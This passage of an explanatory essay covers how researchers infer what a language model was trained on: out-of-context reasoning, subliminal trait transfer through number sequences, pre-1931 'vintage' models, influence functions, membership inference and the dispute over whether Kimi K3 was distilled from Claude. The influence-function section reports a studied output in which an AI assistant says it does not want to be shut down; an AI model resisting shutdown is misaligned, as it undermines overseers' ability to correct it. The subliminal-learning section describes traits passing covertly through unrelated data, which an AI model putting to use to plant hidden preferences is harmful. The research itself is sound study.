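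The method often failed. The models had trouble with functions that combine multiplication and addition. In a harder version, each training document came from one of two functions, with no names to tell them apart. The models predicted the outputs almost perfectly, but when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, they did only somewhat better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, which suggests that newer models may do better still. However, the researchers could not rule out that the improvement came from differences in architecture or fine-tuning rather than size.

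*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reports mixed results with a later model, GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned it on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers every question with "yes" or "no", whichever is wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers checked that the descriptions included no examples of these replies. They then put some examples of the replies into a conversation, as though GPT-4o had written them, and asked it for its name.

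GPT-4o called itself Pangolin more often after German replies than without them. It had trouble producing the other two names, and vowel-heavy replies even made "Axolotl" less likely. Models that had not trained on the descriptions never gave any of the names. GPT-4o's original training must have included a great deal of German, so the Pangolin description may have been the easiest to connect with its examples.

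Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the premises are in the training data and not in the prompt. In a talk given before either of these papers appeared, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) described two ways it might work. The model could retrieve several facts when it answers and combine them internally. Or training could already have combined them, so that the model only has to retrieve the conclusion.

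Treutlein and colleagues favour the second explanation for their results. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the city when they put up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt, although they had not tried to optimise the prompts. The model therefore probably could not have worked out the city on the spot from memorised statements. If they are right, the fine-tuned model was recalling an answer that none of its training documents contained. The same could happen with a logic puzzle, so even proof that a model had recalled its answer would not show that the answer was in its training data.

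### Traits that pass through numbers

A careful reader of the training data could have predicted what the model would learn in all these experiments, but *subliminal learning* is harder to predict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues gave one language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student acquired the same preference, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

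Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about gradients, which the model $y = wx + c$ can illustrate. Suppose the teacher and student both start at $w = c = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.05. The teacher takes one step on the example (3, 1), which moves it to $w = 0.3$, $c = 0.1$. The trait is that it now outputs 1 for an input of 3. For an input of −1, it outputs −0.2.

The student takes one training step on (−1, −0.2). The slopes are −0.4 for $w$ and 0.4 for $c$, so it moves to $w = 0.02$, $c = -0.02$. Its output for an input of 3 rises from 0 to 0.04, towards the teacher's 1, although it trained only on an input of −1.

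This is no accident. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the student's training inputs. If both models start from the same weights, their outputs on those inputs differ by approximately $J\Delta$. Under squared error, the student's step is then $s = 2\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

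$$\Delta \cdot s = 2\eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If that change was a gradient step that taught the trait, a sufficiently small student step with a positive overlap also brings the student closer to the trait, whatever the training inputs are about. The student picks up nothing only if the teacher's change had no effect on the teacher's outputs for those inputs, which makes $J\Delta$ zero.

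The argument depends on the shared starting point. If the student starts at $w = 0$, $c = -1$ instead, the same training example lowers its output for 3 from −1 to −1.16, away from the teacher's 1. When the two models start from different weights, the difference in their outputs includes their initial difference, and the overlap is no longer a square. The argument also assumes small steps and access to the teacher's exact outputs. Real students are trained for many steps, often using only numbers sampled from the teacher.

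Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initialisations, which suggested that a shared initialisation might be necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because two networks map preferences to shifts in the numbers in the same way only if they start out very similar. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose training histories they could compare. For each student, they trained a control on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They then counted how often a student gave the preferred animal a higher probability than every control did.

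| Models | What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
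| OLMo | Training text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer without shared initial weights is therefore possible, but usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. Sharing initial weights helped much more than sharing the data order in the Pythia models, but no more than sharing the text in the OLMo models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after fine-tuning long enough to damage the models' general language ability. The controls showed similar damage but did not acquire the preference, so the damage cannot explain the transfer.

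The numbers may be more related to the animal than they look. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences. They then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any other pattern. In three versions of the Pythia model, these sequences still produced between 40 and 92 per cent of the original transfer. In OLMo the range was only 5 to 36 per cent, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. So the preference changes which numbers the teacher writes and, in some models, also how it arranges them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that much of the signal is in a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

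What a student learns from the numbers also depends on how far along its own training is. Numbers from a teacher based on one intermediate version of Pythia gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave that version. Whether a list of numbers makes a model like bears therefore depends on the student's weights as well as the numbers.

This method can transfer more than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on number sequences learned to switch to French after a female name, although the sequences contained neither names nor French. The paper also tested whether students could acquire an ability in a stricter sense, by having them predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. Students learned to do this in part, but always less well than the teacher, and only when they trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it picked. Transferring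 an ability through unrelated text seems considerably harder than transferring a preference.

This matters for current assistants because their training data typically include text written by models. If an assistant has an odd preference, its developers could read every training document without finding the source.

### Models with a cut-off year

GPT-3.5 had to infer that City 50337 was Paris, but its original training data already included a lot of text about Paris. To withhold a whole subject, researchers must also control the original training data, for example by using only text from before a certain year.

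Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes another family of "vintage" models, Ranke-4B, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

Python did not exist before 1931, so Levine and colleagues used it to test whether "vintage" models, trained on text from before then, could learn something entirely new to them. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and gave vintage and modern models of several sizes 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though larger vintage models did somewhat better than smaller ones. The vintage models' correct solutions were all either one-line programs,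 such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. Talkie solved this by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. But a model that copies the example with small random changes might also make this change within 100 attempts, so a single success is weak evidence of understanding.

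The modern models' advantage in Python is strong evidence that examples in training matter, but some of talkie's weakness may come from poor transcription instead of missing subjects. Software transcribed the old books from scans and made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Transcription is unlikely to explain the whole gap in Python, though, because talkie performed similarly to its twin on basic language and number tests.

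No one yet knows whether a vintage model could arrive at a later scientific idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with the helicopter, the photocopier and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but report no results.

### How researchers check the cut-off

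Success in such a test would prove little if the training data included later text. Such text can get in because old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and library records can have the wrong date. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-weight version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a filter that Levine and colleagues built to remove anachronistic documents.

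Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the improbability each model assigned to a short description of each event. For the vintage models, improbability rose for events around the cut-off year and stayed higher for later events, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat. This shows that most later text is missing from the vintage models' training data, but it doesn't rule out a few leaked documents, which would hardly affect the averages.

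The second test asked the models to explain an event and give its year. At most 0.1 per cent of answers about events after the cut-off were fully correct, or 0.9 per cent if the year did not have to be right. For TypewriterLM, this is weak evidence against leakage, because its best-scoring chat version gave fully correct answers for only 6.2 per cent of events before its cut-off. It could have trained on many documents about later events and still been unable to answer questions about them. Talkie answered 34.5 per cent of the earlier events fully correctly, so its low score on later events is stronger evidence against leakage.

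Luo and colleagues found out why TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which a date filter should have kept out of its training data. Some journal volumes in its largest collection of books carried the year in which the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

Fine-tuning a vintage model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Talkie's developers used Claude, a current model, to judge its answers, and one version of talkie began to write in the numbered lists common on the web. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words came from an old source text or a short list of common function words. This guards against modern vocabulary, but a modern model still wrote some of the questions and helped choose the answers.

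*Lüshi-1840* (2026) checks a model of classical Chinese differently, by testing it on long annals that historians compiled after the cut-off, with an entry for each year. Since the entries for years before and after the cut-off come from the same kind of book, differences in style are less likely to distort the comparison.

### Abilities that need similar examples

Style matters a good deal. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues kept only scenes that would have made sense before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose of that period.

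| Model | Training text up to | Accuracy, modern wording | Accuracy, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

After the rewriting, the two modern models lost between 7 and 12 percentage points, while the two oldest gained about 4. The change for talkie was not statistically significant. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder or easier, all the models should have moved in the same direction, so a model's score on what looks like a test of common sense depends partly on how closely the wording resembles its training text. *Chronologic* (2026) found that models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than random guessing when choosing the authentic continuation of an old passage, because the wrong answers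 sounded more modern. Fine-tuning on text from the period made a weak model significantly better at this.

Evans described similar evidence from fine-tuning experiments in 2023, in which models read that a chatbot called Pangolin replies in German and then had to behave like Pangolin. The models failed completely when the training data stated each fact in only one way, but succeeded when it included about 300 paraphrases of each fact. None of the paraphrases was an example of Pangolin's replies, so the behaviour appeared without matching examples.

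Models fine-tuned on a fact stated in one order failed to answer questions that reversed it. Researchers fine-tuned models on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The models could then identify Daphne Barrington, but when asked who had directed *A Journey Through Time*, they assigned her name no more probability than a random name from the same data. This held for models with between 330 million and 175 billion weights, and neither longer training nor other kinds of content helped.

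The models in *Connecting the Dots*, however, could reverse functions they had learned. After training only on a function's outputs for given inputs, they gave a possible input for a given output 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in the control. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to invert simple functions in their original training. That training could not have connected an invented film to its invented director.

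"No matching examples" covers very different situations. Liu and colleagues' models had near-copies, GPT-3.5 had thousands of distances and a good knowledge of geography, and the students in the subliminal experiments usually had a teacher that was almost identical to them. Estimating how likely a model is to solve knights-and-knaves puzzles without having trained on any therefore requires specifying what else is in the data. The ability may appear quite often if the text still contains proofs, computer programs and other logic puzzles, but may almost never appear if the text contains none of these.

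Luo and colleagues suggest using vintage models to study how reasoning and memorisation interact, since these models are less likely to have memorised modern tests. The pre-1931 text used to train talkie includes plenty of mathematics and philosophy but no Python, and presumably very few puzzles about knights and knaves. If talkie could solve new puzzles of this kind after being told the rules, it would probably not be relying on memorised solutions. If it failed, the cause might be the shortage of such puzzles in its training text, the lack of programs, or errors in the scanned books.

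## Tracing the outputs of large models to training documents

Developers could test whether a document contributed to a model's answer by deleting the document, training again and comparing the two models. But each document would require another full training run, and a large model's training data contain far too many documents for that. Researchers therefore try to estimate what retraining would show. Estimating how much particular training documents contributed to an output is called *training-data attribution*.

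### What an influence function estimates

The best-known method uses *influence functions*, which come from statistics. They estimate how a model's weights, and therefore its outputs, would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

Take the model $y = wx$ again, with ten training examples: nine copies of (1, 2) and one (1, 4). The best weight is 22/10, or 2.2. We can estimate what it would be without (1, 4) from the slope and curvature of the loss. At $w = 2.2$, the loss on that example has a slope of −3.6. The average loss has a curvature of 2, which means its slope rises by 2 when $w$ rises by 1. Dividing −3.6 by 2 gives −1.8. Since the example is a tenth of the data, removing it should change the weight by about −0.18, to 2.02. Retraining without it gives exactly 2.

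For a model with many weights, the formula is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x, \theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of trained weights, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}(x, \theta^*)$ is the gradient of the loss on document $x$. The *Hessian* $H$ is a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. Multiplying the gradient by $-H^{-1}$ gives the predicted change in the weights per unit of extra emphasis on $x$. The quantity to explain is $f$, for example the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and $\nabla f$ is its slope with respect to each weight. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable.

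The estimate is accurate only for small changes. If the odd example is (3, 12) instead of (1, 4), the best weight is 3, and the formula predicts that removing the example lowers it to 2.5. The true value is still 2. The formula is wrong here because it treats the curvature as fixed, when removing this example halves it.

A second limitation matters more for finding where an ability came from. When a model can learn the same thing from many documents, each has little influence, even if the model could not have learned it without the whole group. In the original dataset, removing one of the nine copies of (1, 2) raises the weight by only about 0.02. Nine such increases would bring the weight to 2.38, but a model trained without any of the nine copies has a weight of 4. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model could have learned the same thing without that kind of document.

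### Approximations and checks

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. It used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent of one another. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same approximation and left out the attention layers, counting only the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately.

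The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers of large models stop earlier. Researchers therefore modify the question and estimate how a finished model would change if one document counted more while a penalty kept the model close to its present weights and outputs. The 2023 study checked its estimates against the answer to this modified question. Agreement in that check is evidence that the shortcuts in the calculation work, but it doesn't show how well the scores predict the result of training without the document.

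Ruis and colleagues compared their scores with actual retraining only for fine-tuning. They removed the most influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight model and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random or chose them by a simpler comparison of gradients. Running the same check on the original training of a model that size would be very expensive. The effect of a single document might also be hard to detect, given how much two training runs on the same data can differ.

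Thrush and colleagues used a more direct method to steer GPT-2's weights, calculating the effect of each text through every step of training. This worked for their short training runs, but the original training of even a small language model can take more than a thousand times as many steps.

### Shared words and shared themes

The 2023 study covered four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. Anthropic's summary of its study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes how the influential texts changed with model size. One of the outputs was an AI assistant's statement that it did not want its operators to shut it down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared phrases with the statement, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise unrelated to it. For the largest, they were about survival instincts and AIs with humanlike emotions.

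The same happened with a mathematical word problem. The most influential text for the smallest model only shared the word "clip" with it, while the most influential text for the largest explained how to solve a similar problem. The researchers also translated the shutdown example into Korean and Turkish. English texts that had influenced the original also influenced the translations, much more strongly in the larger models.

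A small fraction of the texts accounted for most of the influence. But each text's influence was much smaller than the amount of information in a typical sentence, so Anthropic concluded that the models were not reciting individual training texts word by word. The assistant that wrote the outputs was larger than any of the four models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* acknowledges that the patterns may not hold for that assistant, since they vary so much with model size.

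### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues extended the word-problem example into a systematic comparison of factual and mathematical questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the world's tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and calculated the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope questions and also solved linear equations. The researchers chose only tasks that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores cover both the steps and the final answers.

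Scoring all the training documents would have taken about as much computation as the original training, so the researchers scored a sample of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, drawn from the whole course of training. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

For the smaller model, the researchers found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions. They found the answer to a mathematical question only twice, both times with the individual steps in separate documents. For the larger model, which got more obscure factual questions, they found the answers to 30 per cent of those and to none of the mathematical questions.

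Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in program code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a short JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from two points. Posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites popular with programmers, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the data overall. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less probable, and the researchers don't yet know why.

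If a model learns a procedure from a document, that document should help with every question that needs the procedure. The researchers tested this by correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one mathematical question strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most pairs of control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation came from the way the models formatted their steps.

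The results on how widely the influence was spread are harder to interpret, because two measures give different results. Suppose that three documents contribute 10, 9 and 8 units to a factual answer, and 4, 1 and 1 to a mathematical one. Each document matters less to the mathematical answer, but the top document supplies two thirds of the total, compared with 37 per cent for the factual answer. The larger model showed roughly this pattern: its mathematical answers depended less on individual documents, relative to the amount of information in the answer, but the influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the concentration may be noise, and for the question where it was greatest, the top document was irrelevant.

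### What the sample can miss

The researchers conclude that the models answer these mathematical questions by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than by retrieving solutions. The main alternative explanation is that the models did retrieve solutions, but from documents so rare that the sample missed them. If the full data held 2.5 trillion tokens, the sample would be a thousandth of it, and a solution that occurred ten times in the full data would have only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

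Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because answers that were in the sample still had little influence. This is a good argument in the case of arithmetic. They searched a random part of the sample and found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and a complete answer to one, in documents outside the top 500. For the slopes and equations, they found only three steps, though their keyword search probably missed some. The larger model's mathematical questions were all of these two kinds, so the absence of its answers from the influential documents is weak evidence, because the sample may have contained hardly any of them. The evidence that these models used procedures comes mostly from the documents that did rank highly and from the correlations.

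The researchers also scored only pretraining data, although the models that wrote the answers had since been fine-tuned on instructions. They justify leaving out the fine-tuning examples by citing work in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened abilities that models already had.

For inferring training data from an ability, the study supports a position between those of the two people who argued about the knights and knaves. A model that can calculate slopes has probably learned from documents about slopes, though it need not have seen the particular problem. Ruis and colleagues tested no logic puzzles, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve an answer that appeared often in training. Influence functions estimate only the effects of small changes to the data, so retraining experiments would be needed to find out how often a model would learn to calculate slopes without *any* document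 on the subject.

### Whether a model has seen a text

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel can't use influence functions, because she doesn't have the training data or, usually, the weights. But she can give the model her text and measure how well it predicts each word. *Membership inference* means using such measurements to try to tell whether a particular text was in the training data.

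A low loss on a text does not by itself show that a model was trained on it, because any model predicts clichés well. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test called LiRA that takes this into account. The researcher trains reference models, some with the text and some without, and records the loss of each on the text. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the investigated model's loss among the models trained with the text, divided by its probability among those trained without it.

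Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training texts they identify while almost never flagging a text that was not in the training data, rather than by their average accuracy. Suppose one test flags 60 per cent of the texts in the training data and 40 per cent of other texts, while a second flags 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The second test misses 98 per cent of the training texts, but a positive result from it is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20 compared with 1.5 for the first.

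LiRA takes a lot of compute, so for years most tests on language models used methods that needed less, and these often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the methods were too weak or whether language models reveal little about which texts they were trained on. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They used 128 of these as reference models in each test.

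The researchers report the *AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. For models trained once on each document in a typical amount of text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. It rose to 0.797 for a model trained on its data ten times. The researchers regard their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve under the same conditions.

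For many individual texts, the test had close to a 50% chance of recognising them, and the result could change with the random seed. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 287 had not been in the training data. Half of all the candidate texts had been in it, so a text from the training data was only about 2.5 times as likely to score that high as one from outside it.

A text can evidently leave a statistical trace in a model without the model being able to reproduce it. None of the 713 texts that the test had identified correctly was recoverable in practice. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts, each giving the model the opening and letting it continue, for a 90 per cent chance of success.

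### The missing comparison

Hayes and colleagues could count their false positives because they had trained the models themselves. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can do this for a commercial model. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model without it. Estimating it would require several models that differ from the commercial one only in having been trained without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and even if they did, they could not afford to repeat the training.

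A common substitute is to run the test on texts written after the model was trained. But newer texts also differ from older ones in other ways. A Wikipedia article about an event in February 2023 contains names and dates to which an older model would assign low probability, whatever it had trained on. A test that separates old articles from new ones may therefore be detecting only their dates, rather than whether the model trained on them.

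Even with well-matched texts, the substitute measures the test's error rate on other texts, which can differ from its error rate on the text in dispute. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all models have a low loss by chance, without having trained on it, while every model has a high loss on all other unseen texts. A researcher with a single model who tried the test on a thousand of those other texts would see no false positives and report an error rate of zero, although the true rate for the text in dispute is 50 per cent.

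A newspaper might instead compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. All the versions should be about equally predictable to a model that trained on none of them. But other websites quote and summarise published articles, so a model trained on those websites could assign the published version a higher probability without having trained on the article itself.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also frequently flagged unseen examples as training data when they closely resembled training examples. They concluded that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably tell which of them were in the training data. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, present an addition to existing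 tests that they say guarantees a limit on the expected share of flagged examples that were not in the training data. For a commercial model, Zhang and colleagues' objection would still apply if the guarantee relied on known unseen texts that differ from the one in dispute.

There is a way to get a known error rate, provided the author prepares in advance. Suppose that a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later, someone measures the model's loss on that number and on all the other numbers the site could have drawn. If the model never trained on the number, its choice is independent of the model, and the site's number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it comes among the best $k$ out of $N$ is then at most

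$$\frac{k}{N}$$

With a billion possible numbers, the site's number would rank in the top 1,000 by chance at most once in a million times. This test requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data, because the site drew its number at random. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden watermarks, which rest on the same principle.

Their third option is to get the model to recite a long passage, which they assume would almost never happen unless the model had trained on that passage. The previous section's experiments with deleted passages make that assumption doubtful when near-copies remain in the data.

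### From weights back to data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* presents a method of searching for fine-tuning data using a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The method calculates how each document in a large collection of public text would move the weights. It then picks documents one at a time so that their combined effect points from the old weights towards the new ones. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

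In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four topics, then searched 10,000 Wikipedia passages for 1,000 that could replace the original training data. A new model trained on the selected passages sorted 80.1 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 65.6 per cent for one trained on 1,000 random passages and 88.3 per cent for one trained on the original data. On two other tasks, models trained on selected passages also did better than those trained on random ones, but scored 17 and 28 percentage points below those trained on the original data.

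The selected passages were hardly closer in meaning to the original data than random passages were, scoring 1.07 against 1.11 on a measure of the distance between two datasets. In a separate check, replacing all the selected texts with original ones reduced the distance to 0.685. The method therefore recovered data with a similar *effect*, and a model could learn much of how to classify news articles from an encyclopaedia. This was partly because the labels passed on some of what the fine-tuned model had learned.

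As the researchers increased the share of original data in the collection, the selection became more accurate and more similar to the original data. So the method may be able to pick out the true documents if they are among the candidates, although the Wikipedia passages did well without them.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the strongest models with public weights. A few days later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," as quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Fable is a model in the Claude family, and distilling it means training another model on its outputs.

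Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several experts objected to the lack of evidence for the claims. A Moonshot employee noted that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 learned most of what it knows from Fable's public version, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in a short final round of fine-tuning, or that it had used earlier Claude models.

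K3's abilities do little to settle the matter. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small model on worked solutions from three companies' models and tested it on school mathematics problems. The small model's accuracy rose from under 1 per cent to 52 per cent with solutions from Google's Gemini, 54 per cent with Claude's and 55 per cent with those from OpenAI's GPT. These results are too close for anyone to tell from the final score alone which model supplied the solutions.

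Users reported that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, but the web contains many conversations with Claude, so a model could pick up the name without its developer deliberately collecting Claude's outputs. Style may be more revealing. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that telling Kimi to act as Claude did not change its style or behaviour, and suggests that any Claude material in its training had merged into its single default character.

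The most detailed public experiment is in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). The experiment used samples of Claude Opus 4.8's *reasoning traces*, the text that the model writes before its answer and that Anthropic keeps hidden. K3 attempted thirty difficult problems, half of them in science and mathematics, under two conditions. In one, it reasoned and answered by itself. In the other, the researchers started its reasoning with the first 1 per cent of Opus's trace for the same problem and let K3 continue. In the examples printed in the paper, this opening was four to ten tokens long, such as "This is a known".

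They then measured how many of the short word sequences in Opus's visible answer also appeared in K3's. For comparison, they repeated the test with another model, Inkling, and with openings that K3 and Inkling supplied to each other.

| Model tested | Source of the opening and of the answer for comparison | Overlap on science and maths, without → with opening | Overlap on other subjects, without → with opening |
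|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

Only the two changes in the first row were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. K3's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems. A few words of Opus's reasoning evidently bring out an Opus-like style in K3. The other rows make it unlikely that just any opening would have this effect on any model.

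The change in overlap is much more informative than its absolute level. Without any opening, K3's answers overlapped more with Inkling's than with Opus's in both groups of subjects. On science and maths, this overlap with Inkling was higher than the overlap with Opus even after the Opus opening. The figures use different reference answers, so they are not strictly comparable, but they illustrate how much two models can share without copying, because developers train on much of the same web text and reward similar qualities in an answer.

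The strength of the evidence depends on the alternative explanation. If K3 had never trained on anything written by Claude, the shift would be surprising, though one comparison model is too few to say how surprising. K3 might have learned a tidy style with headings from many sources, and Opus's phrasing might happen to trigger it. Testing K3 on openings that people had written in the same tone would help to check this. The shift is probably about as likely if K3 learned from Claude's answers on public websites, or from datasets that other people had compiled, as if Moonshot collected the outputs itself, so it does little to distinguish between those histories. The experiment also used Opus 4.8, so it has little bearing on Kratsios's specific claim about Fable.

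Joachim Schaeffer, a co-author, was similarly cautious in an interview for The Stack's *Stolen valor*. He said "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior", although the behaviour was consistent with distillation.

Records of who used a model are a different kind of evidence. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian article based on Bloomberg reporting, Anthropic later said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts to reach Claude. In one case, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude models, mostly Opus, and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot then trained Kimi on those answers. China's commerce ministry had earlier dismissed such accusations as having no factual or legal basis.

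If the records are accurate, they show that Moonshot obtained Claude's outputs, which the experiment on style could not show. Concluding that Moonshot trained on them requires a further inference, and Anthropic is a party to the dispute. The alleged forwarding also makes the earlier anecdotes harder to interpret, because a user who saw "Kimi" call itself Claude may have been talking to Claude. It does not affect the experiment with the openings, because the researchers ran K3 through a separate company, Fireworks.

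Zhang and colleagues' random numbers could in principle connect the two kinds of evidence. If Anthropic had placed such numbers in some of its answers to suspicious accounts, anyone with K3's public weights could test whether the model assigns them a higher probability than numbers Anthropic had never used. The test would have a known false-positive rate, but a negative result would not clear Moonshot, since a model may retain very little of a number that appeared only once in its training data.

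## Thought experiments about training history and lookup tables

Suppose Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, and another company arrived at exactly the same weights by coincidence, without using those answers. The two models would perform the same computation on every input, because the weights and the architecture determine every number in it, even though a court might treat the two companies very differently. If one model works out the puzzle about Oliver and Jacob through intermediate results, the other does too.

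A model's history therefore bears on its present computation only as evidence about its weights. Let $C$ be the claim that the model recalls its answer to the puzzle, $w$ its weights (together with the architecture) and $D$ its training data. Then

$$P(C \mid w, D) = P(C \mid w)$$

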